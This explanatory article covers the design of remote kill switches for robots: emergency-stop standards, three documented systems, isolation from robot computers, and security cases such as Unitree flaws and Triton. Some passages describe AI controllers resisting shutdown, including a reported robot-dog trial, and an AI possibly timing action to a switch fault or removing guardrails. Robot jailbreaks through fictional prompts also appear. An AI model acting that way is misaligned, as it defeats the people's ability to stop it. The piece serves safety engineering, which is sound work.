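# Remote kill switches for robots: proof, openness, isolation and cutting the power

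## What is a remote kill switch for a robot, and what would make it trustworthy?

A remote kill switch is a device that lets a person stop a robot from a distance, whatever the robot's own computers are doing. It developed from the emergency stop, the red button on or near most factory machines, and follows many of the same principles. But it has to work in a harder setting, because the operator may be in another building, and the robot's computers may have crashed, may be under an intruder's control, or may be running an AI that does not cooperate.

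Interest in such devices has grown as robots have moved from fenced cells into hospitals, streets and homes. In *AI robots can go rogue*, the AI safety researcher Barez (2026) calls for safety layers that work even when the AI is wrong, including a physical emergency brake. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, speaking as chief product officer of the robot maker Agility Robotics, said that humanoid robots lacked even a basic red-button stop.

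### The ordinary emergency stop

The simplest emergency stop is a loop of wire with a button in it. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a handbook from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a typical circuit. The motor draws its current through a contactor, a heavy-duty relay that stays closed only while a small control current flows through its coil. This control current passes through the emergency stop button, whose contacts are normally closed, meaning that they conduct until someone presses the button. Pressing it breaks the loop, so the coil loses its current, the contactor opens and the motor loses power, all without a computer.

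An emergency stop button breaks a circuit because, if it had to close one to stop the machine, a severed wire would go unnoticed until someone needed the button. With normally closed contacts, a broken wire stops the machine at once, as Dahlen explains in *What are the attributes of an emergency stop pushbutton?*. *Applying Fail-Safe Solutions to Protect Motor Control Systems* gives the same outcome for a loss of control power and for a broken coil. Engineers call this design fail-safe because a fault in the switch, or the loss of its signal or supply, stops the machine.

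The choice of parts matters as well. Hauke and colleagues point out that a contactor with no current in its coil has nothing to pull it closed, whereas a transistor that is switched off can begin to conduct because of an internal fault. But the contactor circuit has no fault detection, and if the contacts weld together, the motor keeps running after someone presses the button. The handbook gives the average probability of a dangerous failure as 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one per century of continuous operation. That places the circuit at performance level (PL) c, on a scale from a (weakest) to e (strongest). Another scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), serves the same purpose.

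ISO 13850 is the international standard for emergency stops. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action start the emergency stop, and that the stop be available at all times and override every other function. The stop stays in effect until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset may permit a restart but must not cause one. The previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), requires that the button latch when pressed, that its contacts separate by direct mechanical force and not by a spring, and that a person be able to reset it only where the stop began.

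ISO also treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and other safeguards, never a replacement for them. It also holds that a person should not have to weigh the consequences before pressing it. That is reasonable for a conveyor belt, but much harder to achieve for a drone in flight or a legged robot that may fall when it loses power.

### Stop categories and protective stops

Cutting the power at once is not always the quickest way to make a machine safe. An unbraked saw blade, for example, may spin on for a dangerously long time. IEC (2016), the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the electrical equipment of machines in its standard IEC 60204-1, which distinguishes three stop categories:

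- Category 0: the power to the motors goes off immediately, and the machine comes to rest as friction, gravity or a mechanical brake dictates.
- Category 1: the machine makes a controlled halt with its motors powered, and the power goes off once it has stopped.
- Category 2: the machine makes a controlled halt and its motors stay powered.

The 2006 ISO text allows categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops and leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment of the machine. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, category 2 is unsuitable for stopping in the event of danger. It has other uses, though. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, from the US workplace safety regulator OSHA, describes a robot that holds a monitored standstill while a worker is nearby and resumes by itself when its sensors detect that the area is clear.

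Category 1 is a problem for any robot whose computers are suspect, because the electronics that drive the motor usually also control the braking. One of the circuits in Hauke and colleagues addresses this with a timer. Pressing the button makes the machine's controller brake the motor and also starts a delay relay, which opens the main contactor when the time runs out. The final loss of power doesn't depend on the controller, although a faulty controller can keep the machine moving until the delay ends.

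Robots commonly also have a protective stop, a controlled stop meant to prevent danger rather than respond to an emergency already under way. In Doosan Robotics' *Safety-Rated Stop Function*, part of a robot manual, a person triggers the emergency stop by pressing a switch, while protective equipment triggers the protective stop. A typical example of such equipment is a light curtain that detects someone entering the robot's area. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both stops, with the emergency stop independent of the protective stop.

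Makers differ in what happens after each stop. On one robot arm from UFACTORY, the emergency stop ends the program and turns off the power, and a person must reset it by hand. The protective stop only suspends the program, leaves the power on and can reset automatically. Other makers let the installer choose the stop category. The manual section *Robot stopping functions*, for example, allows category 0 or 1 for either stop. Reliability targets can also differ. Doosan Robotics lists 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for its emergency stop and 4.63 × 10⁻⁷ for its protective stop, about sixteen times as many. A remote kill switch belongs with the emergency stops, since a person triggers it and the robot should stay off until a person decides to restart it.

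### When the robot moves and the person is far away

A stop button on a machine helps only people who can reach it. Reaching the button on a robot that roams freely may mean walking into danger, and reaching one on a flying drone is impossible. A remote kill switch therefore puts the button on a transmitter, and a receiver on the robot must open the power circuit when it gets the signal.

*Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a system of this kind that engineers at the US Army Research Laboratory built for tests with several drones at once. The ground station has a row of switches, and each drone carries a small unit with its own battery, radio and microcontroller. When a kill command arrives, the unit opens a relay and cuts the power to the drone's flight controller. This works even if the flight controller has already failed.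 The drone then crashes, which the engineers preferred to letting it fly out of the test area. One switch kills every drone together, because an operator watching several may be unable to tell which of them has malfunctioned.

Replacing the wire with a radio link removes the wire's fail-safe property. A cut wire opens the contactor, but a receiver that only waits for a stop command does nothing when the signal is lost. It stays in the same state whether the operator sees no need to stop the robot or the transmitter's battery is flat. Designers can restore the fail-safe property with a heartbeat, a message repeated at a fixed rate. If the heartbeat stops, the receiver treats this as a fault and cuts the power. The enabling device that workers hold while programming a robot arm applies a similar idea by hand. OSHA explains that the robot can move only while the worker keeps the switch in its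 middle position, and that letting go or squeezing harder stops it.

With a heartbeat, every gap in radio coverage stops the robot. A break in communication can also be harmful. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* reports that when the company gave its humanoid Digit an external safety controller, communication problems made the robot fall.

The receiver also adds parts that the wire loop doesn't have. Marshall and Everson used a hobbyist microcontroller board running their own code and a solid-state relay, which switches current with semiconductors instead of a contactor's moving contacts. Such parts are small, light and cheap, which is an advantage on a drone. But they reintroduce the problem that a transistor can fail either on or off, and they add software that may contain errors.

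### Malfunction, hijack and an AI that resists

How much a kill switch must withstand depends on why the robot needs to be stopped. In a warehouse robot with a simple remote stop, the operator's command travels over the building's wireless network to the robot's main computer, which opens the contactor.

Suppose first that the robot malfunctions. Its camera misreads a shadow and it drives towards the edge of a loading dock. The operator presses the button, the computer receives the command and the robot stops. The design is adequate here because the fault in the vision system didn't affect the path from the button to the contactor. If the main computer had frozen, the stop would have failed too, which is a good reason to use a separate receiver even where nobody expects an attack.

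Now suppose an intruder has taken over the main computer. The operator's command arrives as before, but the intruder controls the software that receives it and keeps the contactor closed. The stop has failed, even though no part has broken, because it relied on the computer it was supposed to override.

An attacker can also direct a robot without breaking into it. Barez and colleagues manipulated a range of AI-controlled robots using only text prompts. The robots rejected openly malicious commands but accepted harmful ones presented as fiction, and in one trial a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as places for an explosive. Such an attack works on the robot's planning and may leave the stop path intact, so it tests the switch less severely than control of the whole computer would. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a security study of the Unitree G1, argues that the security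 practices being set with the humanoids now under test will persist as the technology matures.

The third situation is an AI controller that resists being stopped. If the warehouse robot has a separate receiver, with its own battery and radio and no data connection to the main computer, an intruder's software can't block the stop command. But if the robot has arms, its controller can still move them, so a receiver in a plastic box within reach has to withstand attack by the robot itself. The radio link also has to cope with a robot that can walk out of range. A hijacker could exploit the same weaknesses, but one working over a network loses control when the connection drops, while an AI running on board doesn't need a connection.

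Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for the safety of physical AI, argue that a system with physical access to its own hardware could remove its guardrails, which makes safety mechanisms mounted on the robot much harder to protect. They offer this as an intuition about future systems and cite no robot that has done it. Designing for the possibility is still sensible, because a switch already installed in thousands of robots is expensive to replace.

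The usual reliability figures, such as 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, are of little use in the second and third situations. They describe parts that fail by chance, but an intruder, or an AI that resists being stopped, can target the weakest part at the worst moment.

### Stopping a body and stopping a model

Companies already sell kill switches for AI software. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The product acts only on computing and access. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

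Stopping a robot's computation does not by itself stop its body, which has momentum and may be holding up a heavy arm. OSHA lists capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders among the places where a robot stores energy, and the University of Illinois' *Robotics Safety* recommends braking systems that keep arms from dropping when the power fails. Shutting down a model in a data centre may not halt a robot, because some of the robot's control has to run in fast local loops. Cutting one robot's power also leaves the model running wherever else it is in use.

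Alt and colleagues note that shutting down a fleet of robots may also require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, which limits how quickly anyone can intervene. A permanent network connection to every robot would avoid the visits but create security and privacy risks. A remote kill switch is meant to stop robots as quickly as a permanent connection would, without letting an attacker do anything worse than stop them.

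### Four requirements

Operators will seldom use such a switch, and most of them will never see inside it. Four requirements would give them grounds for relying on it:

1. A formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that a computer usually checks, shows that the switch's logic meets a written specification, because testing, as Hauke and colleagues observe, may be unable to show that complex chips and software are free of faults.
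2. The switch's code and circuits are public, so that buyers, regulators and independent engineers can look for errors and hidden functions without having to take the manufacturer's word.
3. The switch is isolated, with no path by which the robot's computers could influence it, so that a crash, an intruder or an AI on those computers cannot disable it.
4. The switch can do nothing to the robot except cut its power, so that a person who gains control of the switch can stop the robot but cannot steer it.

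The requirements support one another to some extent. A switch that only opens a contactor needs very little logic, so the proof is short and the published circuit is easy to read. Because the switch is isolated, the proof doesn't need to cover the robot's far larger software.

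## What have working remote kill switches shown?

The US Army Research Laboratory's kill switch for drones comes close to meeting these four requirements, and Marshall and Everson documented it in enough detail for a reader to trace a command from the operator's hand to the relay. The laboratory's safety rules required one observer and one operator for every drone in the air, so a test with many drones would need too many people. Several drones might also malfunction at once, and a drone could leave the test area despite the fail-safes in its flight software.

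Two other research robots, the tracked rescue robot Athena and the scale-model truck AutoRally, have remote stops with public designs. The designs differ, most importantly in what happens when the radio signal stops and in what the stop disconnects.

### From the toggle switch to the relay

The operator of the Army system has a box with a numbered toggle switch for each of eight drones, one switch that kills all of them and one that revives them. A microcontroller in the box reads these switches every 150 milliseconds. While the kill-all switch is on, the microcontroller ignores the others. If only switch 3 is on, the microcontroller passes a single byte meaning "kill unit 3" to a radio, which broadcasts it in the 915 MHz band.

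Every drone has an air unit, which contains the relay. The unit receives the byte and compares it with its own number, which the crew sets beforehand on a row of switches. It reads that number only at start-up, so a switch that vibrates loose in flight can't change it. On unit 3 the byte matches, so the microcontroller raises the voltage on one pin, the solid-state relay stops conducting, and the flight controller loses power.

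Unit 3 then sends back a confirmation, which turns on a light on the operator's box. The box repeats the kill command every 150 milliseconds while the toggle is on, so a message lost to interference delays the stop but doesn't prevent it. The program in the air unit answers heartbeats and opens or closes the relay on command, and it fills three loosely spaced pages of the report.

The revive command closes the relay again. It can't save a drone in the air, because the flight controller always starts up disarmed and won't run the motors until someone arms it. A drone on the ground stays still for the same reason. This satisfies ISO's rule that a reset may permit a restart but must not cause one, but only because of how the flight controller starts up. The same switch would break the rule on a robot that starts moving as soon as it has power.

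The revive switch also acts on every drone at once. To revive only some drones, the operator leaves the kill switches of the others on and then uses the revive-all switch. Every drone regains power for a moment before the box again kills those whose kill switches are on.

### What the tests covered

Marshall and Everson ran all eight air units together on the bench. An indicator light replaced each relay, so they tested the radios and the code but not the cutting of power. The kill commands took effect within a fraction of a second, even when the operator threw several switches at once.

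The confirmations were less dependable. When all eight units replied together, the operator's radio might pick up only four of the replies, apparently at random. The lights on the box also lagged, so an operator could have killed a drone without yet knowing it.

The field tests used three air units. In the first test, two switched lights 28 m from the operator, and the third was on a drone 7 m away, on the ground with its rotors spinning. The flight controller lost power almost at once, but the rotors kept turning for about 2.5 seconds because the motor speed controllers, which feed current to the motors, had a separate power supply that the relay didn't cut. The engineers called the delay "probably acceptable" for their purpose. A drone moving at 10 m/s would cover 25 m in that time.

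The switch therefore cuts power to the computer that commands the motors, while the motor circuits stay live. The motors presumably stop because their speed controllers shut them down when commands cease. The relay's limited capacity may be one reason for this arrangement. Crydom's *DC60 Series* (2014), the datasheet for the relay family that Marshall and Everson cite, lists a maximum load of 3 to 7 amperes, depending on the model. That is enough for a flight controller, but a multirotor drone's motors can draw much more.

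In the second field test, the engineers drove one air unit in the cab of a truck to the far end of the field, 664 m away. The operator's box broadcasts a heartbeat 6.67 times a second, and each air unit answers with its number. The link held over the whole distance except for several gaps of up to a few seconds, which disappeared once the engineers adjusted the antenna. A kill command still worked within a fraction of a second. The radio's specified range is 28 km with a clear line of sight, so the field was too short to find its limit.

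No drone flew in any of these tests. Marshall and Everson expected a better connection to a flying drone than to a truck on the ground, but they advised users to test the range before relying on the switch. They also did not establish how a particular drone would behave if it lost its flight controller while airborne.

The engineers also did not estimate how often the switch might fail. Crydom gives a mean time between failures of 21.4 million hours for the relay at 40 °C, or about 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. But that figure covers only the relay, and they had far more trouble with the radio.

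### A relay that stays closed when the signal is lost

The relay on the drone conducts unless the air unit opens it. If the unit's battery runs flat, its radio fails or the drone flies out of range, the drone keeps flying and the kill switch cannot stop it. Marshall and Everson chose this design so that a fault in the switch would not bring down a working drone. The gaps in the second field test support their reasoning, since a switch that treated a second without a signal as a stop command might have crashed a drone at each gap.

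The laboratory built the switch to stop drones that leave the test area, but a drone doing so is also flying towards the edge of radio range, beyond which nobody can stop it. The operator's box also runs on mains electricity, so a power cut at the site would leave every airborne drone without a working kill switch.

The heartbeat warns the operator about such failures but does not stop the drone. A unit's light goes out after 15 broadcasts without a reply, or 2.25 seconds. By then the operator can probably no longer kill that drone and has to rely on the pilot's controls or the fail-safes in the flight software.

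A kill can also be undone if the air unit's battery fails after the unit has opened the relay. The relay then closes again and restores power to the flight controller. This is fairly harmless for a drone lying on the ground, because the flight controller starts disarmed, but it would not be harmless for a robot that someone had stopped because it was attacking a door.

The engineers could have chosen differently, because Crydom sells one version of the relay that conducts at rest and another that doesn't. With the second version, a flat battery in the air unit would stop the drone. To make losing the radio signal stop it as well, the engineers would have needed to add a timer to the program.

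A kill switch that stops working out of range is defensible for experiments in restricted airspace, where cutting the power means a certain crash and trained staff are watching. It is much harder to defend for a wheeled or tracked robot among people, because such a robot can usually stop where it is without damage. If an intruder may be controlling the robot, the design also gives them a reason to drive it out of range.

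### Commands of a single byte

The commands are short because the engineers found a fault in the radios. A message in the radio's own format takes 19 bytes, and the radio's memory holds 20 of them. If 21 arrived at the same time, the radio crashed, and someone had to turn it off and on again. Several air units replied to every heartbeat, so the memory filled up quickly. Marshall and Everson therefore put the radios into a mode in which they behave like a cable between the microcontrollers, and cut every message to one byte.

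This made the switch more reliable at its most important point, the operator's radio. A crash there would have disabled the kill switches of the whole fleet, and every drone would have kept flying because the relays stay closed without a signal.

But a single byte has no room for anything that identifies the sender. The air unit's program acts on any byte with the right value, so the radio has to provide the protection against forged commands. Digi's *XBee-PRO 900HP/XSC RF Modules*, the maker's guide to this radio family, describes built-in encryption with a 128-bit key that all the radios in a network share. The encryption is off by default, and if the builder doesn't turn it on, the kill switch will still work normally in tests but will also accept forged commands.

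A forged command could do only limited harm, because the air unit can't steer a drone. It could crash one drone or all eight, which is a modest risk on a closed military range but a serious one above a crowd. A forged revive command couldn't return a drone to flight.

Marshall and Everson recommend that future versions use a different radio that supports more than eight units. A radio that could handle more traffic would also leave room for longer commands that include proof of who sent them.

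### Athena: a stop that acts on silence

The remote stop on Athena has the opposite default and activates if no message has arrived for 300 milliseconds. *Athena* (Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes the robot, which was built at the Technical University of Darmstadt, weighs 50 kg and has four movable track arms and a manipulator. A separate circuit board feeds its motors through semiconductor power switches. The motors can run only while the remote stop's receiver holds one of the board's inputs at a high voltage, and they lose power when the stop activates. The system in *Protective Stop* (Open Source Safety Consortium, 2026) also stops when messages cease, and it uses ten heartbeat messages a second.

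The Darmstadt engineers used three radio links at once so that gaps in coverage would not halt the robot. The handheld sender reports its state 20 times a second over Bluetooth Low Energy and over ESP-NOW, a protocol for short messages between the chips in the sender and the receiver. It also reports about nine times a second over LoRa, a slower long-range radio system. Messages on any one link are enough to keep the robot running. When the operator presses the button, the sender transmits the change immediately instead of waiting for the next scheduled report.

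The parts for the sender and receiver cost about €83. The range is roughly 20 m with obstructions and more than 70 m without, which is shorter than that of commercial products.

To measure the delay, Fabian and colleagues had the sender switch the stop 1,000 times in each of five settings:

| Setting | Typical delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Line of sight, 12 m | 8 ± 3 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 m | 8 ± 5 ms | 113 ms |
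| Through a stone wall, 12 m | 33 ± 29 ms | 128 ms |
| Through a closed glass door, 12 m | 8 ± 4 ms | 62 ms |
| Line of sight, 12 m, LoRa only | 249 ± 4 ms | 268 ms |

With all three links working, the signal was never delayed by more than 128 milliseconds, even with the stone wall in the way. LoRa alone was much slower but still within the 300-millisecond limit. At its top speed of 1.5 m/s, Athena would travel about 40 cm during the longest delay in the table, and 45 cm before the stop reacted to a complete loss of signal.

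These times run from when the sender released the stop to when power returned, so they don't measure the cut. Fabian and colleagues preferred to time the return of power because the voltage at their measuring point takes time to fade after a cut, and because the 300-millisecond limit could have interfered. They reason that a message takes equally long whichever state it carries. That is sound for the radio, but the figures don't include the time the tracks need to stop. All five settings were also within 12 m, well short of the stated range.

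The mechanical part of a stop can take longer than the radio part. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) breaks down the stopping time of a humanoid with a wireless safety link. The link accounts for at most 192 milliseconds, while the robot itself took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop. The Army drone's rotors took 2.5 seconds. Adding a brake may therefore shorten a stop more than using a faster radio.

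The signal from Athena's remote receiver goes through the circuit board's microcontroller, so if the microcontroller's program froze with the motors enabled, the handheld sender could not stop the robot. The stop buttons on the robot's arm work even if the microcontroller has failed, because they connect directly to the line that enables the power switches.

### AutoRally: stopping without cutting the power

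AutoRally is a truck at one-fifth scale for research on autonomous driving at the limits of grip. It weighs about 22 kg and can reach 90 km/h. Goldfain, Drews and colleagues (2018), in *AutoRally*, describe a safety system with three layers:

- **Throttle relay.** A button on the operator's radio transmitter controls a relay in the truck that disconnects the throttle signal. The relay also opens if the transmitter's signal fails or the truck's electronics lose power.
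- **Manual control.** Another button takes control away from the onboard computer and gives it to the operator, who then drives the truck with the transmitter.
- **Software stop.** A message called runstop makes a program on the onboard computer end autonomous driving. One button sends it to every truck in radio range, five times a second.

The throttle relay and the switch to manual control use a receiver in the chassis and bypass the onboard computer, so both remain available if the computer crashes. The runstop message is convenient for a fleet, but it works only if the computer it is meant to stop is still running a program that acts on the message.

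None of the layers cuts the power to the motor. Goldfain and colleagues acknowledge that the truck has no true emergency stop, and say that the size, cost and power requirements of one did not suit the vehicle. The motor can deliver 10 horsepower, or about 7.5 kilowatts, from batteries of roughly 30 volts, which implies a current of around 250 amperes. That is more than 35 times the limit of the largest relay in Crydom's series. A contactor for such a current is bulky, and its coil drains the battery for as long as the truck is running.

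Leaving the power on helps at speed because an operator who takes over can still steer and brake. At 90 km/h the truck covers 25 m every second, and if the stop had cut all power, it would have rolled on with nobody able to steer it.

AutoRally's stop works only if the speed controller responds correctly when the throttle signal disappears. If an internal fault made the speed controller drive the motor, opening the relay would have no effect. The Army drone depends on the same response, even though its switch cuts a power supply rather than a signal. Of the three machines, only Athena cuts power to the motors.

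### Which requirements each device met

| Requirement | Army drone switch | Athena | AutoRally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formally verified | No | No | No |
| Public code and circuits | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Isolated from the robot's computers | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Can only cut the power | Nearly | Partly | No |

All three teams relied on testing, and none offered a proof. A proof looks feasible for the Army switch because the air unit's program is so short.

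The builders of Athena and AutoRally published their design files and software. Marshall and Everson printed the source code of both their programs and named the parts, but their report doesn't include the manufacturer's software that also runs on the radio modules. Readers can still find small mistakes in what was printed. In the program for the operator's box, for example, a comment describes the switch test backwards, although the code itself is correct.

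The Army switch was the best isolated, because the air unit's only connection to the flight controller is the supply wire that runs through the relay. Athena has a separate receiver, but its sender also has a "soft" stop button that leaves the power on. That command presumably has to reach the software that moves the robot, but Fabian and colleagues don't describe the route or say whether the main computer can influence the stop board. Two of AutoRally's three layers bypass the onboard computer, and the third runs on it.

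The Army switch also came closest to doing nothing except cutting the power. Whoever controls it can only remove or restore one supply, so they can crash a drone but can't fly it. However, that supply powers the flight controller, not the motors. Marshall and Everson would like to add a soft kill that lets the drone land under control, which would take more than a relay. Athena's stop cuts the right supply, but its sender can also command a soft stop. AutoRally does not meet the requirement to only cut power at all, because the transmitter that stops the truck can also drive it.

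## Can the switch be isolated from the robot it controls?

The Army drone switch shares only a supply wire with the flight controller it cuts off. Few robots have such a convenient place for a switch, because their computers, motors, radios and batteries usually share circuit boards and cables. Any shared part may let the robot's software affect the switch.

A useful test of isolation is whether an intruder who had replaced every program on the robot could change how the switch behaves. If the robot can send the switch a message, the intruder probably could, even if the switch checks a password first, because the checking code may contain an error.

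### The layers of isolation

The processor is the most obvious part to separate. Operating systems partly isolate programs on the same computer from each other, but an intruder who controls the operating system controls them all. The switch therefore needs its own microcontroller, or a circuit simple enough to work without one.

Even if the switch and the robot run on separate processors, they can still share memory. Suppose the switch cuts the power after 300 milliseconds without a heartbeat, and reads that limit from a settings file on the robot's drive. Software on the robot could change the limit to a month, and the switch would still follow its program correctly but wait a month before cutting the power.

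If a robot shares its power supply with a fail-safe switch, cutting off that supply would only stop the robot. A supply at the wrong voltage is a bigger problem. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which covers the devices US test ranges use to end the flight of errant rockets, tells designers to allow for voltages outside the specified range, because low voltage can make a processor behave unpredictably. An attacker could also disturb the voltage deliberately, which *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* lists among the possible attacks on the Unitree G1. The solution is a separate battery for the switch, with a voltage monitor that opens the contactor if the battery weakens.

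The coil that holds the contactor closed can take its current from the robot's main battery, through a small relay inside the switch, rather than from the separate battery. A coil that draws 5 watts would empty a 20 watt-hour battery in four hours. With this wiring, the robot can cause a stop by withholding the current, but it can't keep the contactor closed once the relay has opened, as long as no other wire reaches the coil.

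The switch should also have its own radio, because a switch that gets its commands over the robot's Wi-Fi relies on the robot to pass them on.

The connection used for updates is easier to overlook. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a study of consumer robots, found that updates to the firmware, or built-in software, of a powered exoskeleton from Hypershell had only a checksum to protect them. A checksum is a short number calculated from a file to reveal accidental damage. Anyone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new one. A digital signature is much better, because producing one requires a secret key that only the manufacturer should hold. But a switch that receives signed updates through the robot's main computer still has a data connection to that computer, and its safety depends on the code that checks the signatures.

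A switch that never accepts updates avoids this problem. Deshapriya's forum post *Safeguarding Humanity* proposes that every robot's main processor should draw its power through a chip that nobody can reprogram after manufacture. The post gives few details about how the chip would receive its command, but a fixed program suits a kill switch, which has only one job. However, a manufacturer who finds an error has to replace hardware.

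The switch also needs its own enclosure, so a technician who opens the robot to change a fan has no reason to touch it.

A line that carries data only from the switch to the robot does not break the switch's isolation. Engineers can build one with a light source on the switch's side and a light sensor on the robot's side, so that nothing can travel back. However, the robot's software would learn the state of the switch, and an AI trying to avoid being stopped could wait until the switch reported a fault before acting.

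### A legged robot, part by part

Legged robots are a demanding case because they have little spare room and can do serious damage. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, calculates that a 50 kg robot moving at 3 m/s carries about 225 joules of energy, enough to injure someone severely. The table lists the parts such a robot normally shares with its kill switch and what an isolated switch would need.

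| Part | What the robot normally shares | What isolation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | One pack feeds the computers, motors and accessories | A small separate battery for the switch's logic |
| Battery management chip | It can disconnect the pack, and often exchanges data with the main computer | No data line from the chip to the switch |
| Power bus | The motors and computers draw on the same conductors | A contactor that carries all the motor current, with no route around it |
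| Main board | Computing, power distribution and wireless on one board | A separate board for the switch |
| Service port | Power, data and safety wiring in one connector | A separate connector, or a wire loop that carries no data |
| Antenna's surroundings | The robot's own transmitters, metal body and moving limbs | A position that the limbs can't cover, and tests with the robot's radios on |
| Update service | One program installs new software throughout the robot | No connection to that program |

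The power bus is the only part that the switch has to share with the robot, because the switch can't cut a current that doesn't pass through it. If a robot has two batteries so that one can be changed while the other keeps it running, the contactor has to come after the point where their cables join, so that it cuts off both.

According to the G1's teardown, a single circuit board behind the chest plate does the computing and distributes the power. It holds the main processor, the transistors that control the motor current, and the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module. A switch on the same board would share nearly everything with the robot. An isolated switch would have to go between the battery and the board, where it would turn off the computers along with the motors.

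Morin, Deguire and colleagues (2011), in *Robot deployed weapon system and safing method*, patented this arrangement for an armed robot on tracks. A module with its own radio, controller and relay connects the robot's batteries to the rest of its circuits. It breaks the connection when the operator presses a kill switch or the heartbeat stops. The inventors preferred a longer range for the module's radio than for the one that steers the robot, so that an operator who had lost control could still stop the robot.

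Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, offers more places to connect a switch. The company's *Electrical Interface* describes two accessory ports, each with a 25-pin connector that carries battery power, Ethernet and four safety loops. Boston Dynamics' *Spot GXP* (2023) describes an expansion unit for these ports that supports a hardware interlock on the motor power. A builder could connect a separate receiver to one of the loops and leave the Ethernet pins unused. The switch would then be isolated if the other end of the loop feeds the coil of a contactor, because Spot's computers could not override it, but not if a computer reads the loop and controls the response.

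Spot's ordinary stops show the usual compromise between remote access and isolation. DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* explains that a button at the rear of the body cuts power to the motors. A distant operator has to use the software stop, which lets the motors run only while Spot is in regular contact with designated devices, such as the operator's tablet. This is fail-safe if the signal is lost, but it relies on software on the robot to detect the loss and stop the motors.

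Accessories can also bring the stop closer to a network. The add-on computer described in Boston Dynamics' *Spot CORE IO* (2023) has an emergency stop interface in the same unit as Ethernet, USB and a 5G modem. It accepts only signed firmware and checks its software when it starts. These are sound protections for a networked computer, but a switch without a network connection wouldn't need most of them.

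### Would better security on the main computer be enough?

Isolation adds weight, cost and another battery to maintain, so a manufacturer may prefer to secure the main computer and send the stop command through it. The G1 is a good test of this approach. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* calls the G1's security architecture probably the most complex in any commercial robot so far, with encrypted settings and passwords that change each time it starts.

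Even so, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reports a flaw in the G1's wireless set-up procedure that gave the researchers full control of the main computer. The procedure used the same encryption keys in every unit. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) reports such a key in Unitree's robot dog, the Go2. All of the Go2's later control channels depend on the trust established during set-up.

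When every robot has the same key, a flaw in one exposes the whole fleet. Sabouri's survey includes an attack on Unitree robots that could spread between robots over Bluetooth, and contrasts Unitree's shared credentials with Spot's separate keys for each robot. The comparison relies on public documents and disclosed flaws, so it can't show that Spot is free of other weaknesses. If a fleet's stop commands went through the robots' main computers, an attack that spread this way could disable the stop commands across the whole fleet.

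Besides intruders, the manufacturer may also have access to a robot. Sabouri describes a remote access service on Unitree robots that kept a connection open to the manufacturer's servers, possibly without the operator knowing. The G1's update service also stays connected to outside servers. Anyone who took over those servers might be able to reach the robots too.

In IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to reduce the danger by turning off Bluetooth and connecting the robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. Makris was worried that a British police force had begun testing a Go2 with the flaw. The precautions are worth taking, but an operator needs a kill switch most when they have failed.

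The robot's own AI may also interfere with the switch. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, published in February 2026, an AI controlling a robot dog acted to prevent its shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials, but the stop ran through software that the AI could change. With a separate receiver and contactor, the stop would not have depended on that software.

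### Triton and the maintenance connection

A switch that is isolated when it leaves the factory may not stay isolated. In August 2017, malware called Triton reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical refinery in Saudi Arabia. These controllers were separate from the ones that ran the plant, and their only task was to shut down the process if it became dangerous. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) reports that the attackers had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system.

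The attackers used the connection through which engineers programmed the safety controllers. The equipment had a key switch that prevented arbitrary changes to the safety program when set to "run". But Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an early analysis by a security company, found that the switch had been set to "program" while the plant was operating.

The malware could have rewritten the safety program to let dangerous conditions continue. It failed because a check inside the controller detected a problem and shut the process down safely. The refinery lost production, but the malware caused no physical damage.

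Redundancy would not have helped. The controller had three processors that ran the same program and voted on every decision, so two could overrule a faulty third. Voting works well against random faults, but if an intruder gives all three processors the same bad program, they will all vote the same way.

The accounts differ on whether the equipment was at fault. Dragos, writing about a month after finding the malware, concluded that it exploited no inherent vulnerability in the manufacturer's products. Jeffries and colleagues, who had later analyses to draw on, describe a previously unknown flaw in the controller's firmware. A kill switch should withstand both a careless setting and an error in its own code, and having no programming connection would protect it in either case.

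Connections like the refinery's are common. Dragos explains that safety controllers are isolated in theory, but plants often connect them to the wider network to collect data, and may not know about every connection. One compromise is a firewall that only allows reading. A one-way link is stronger, and a completely separate network is stronger still, but the plant can then no longer use the safety sensors' readings for ordinary control. Nozomi Networks' *New TRITON ICS Malware Is Bold and Important* recommends letting data flow only outwards from the safety system, locking the key and raising an alert when anyone turns it.

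A company with a thousand robots will have equally good reasons to connect its kill switches, such as checking battery levels, collecting fault records and correcting errors without sending out a technician. The safest design has no port for any of this. If a programming port is unavoidable, it could be inside the enclosure, with a mechanical interlock that keeps the contactor open while a cable is plugged in. Nobody could then put the robot back to work with the switch still in its programming state.

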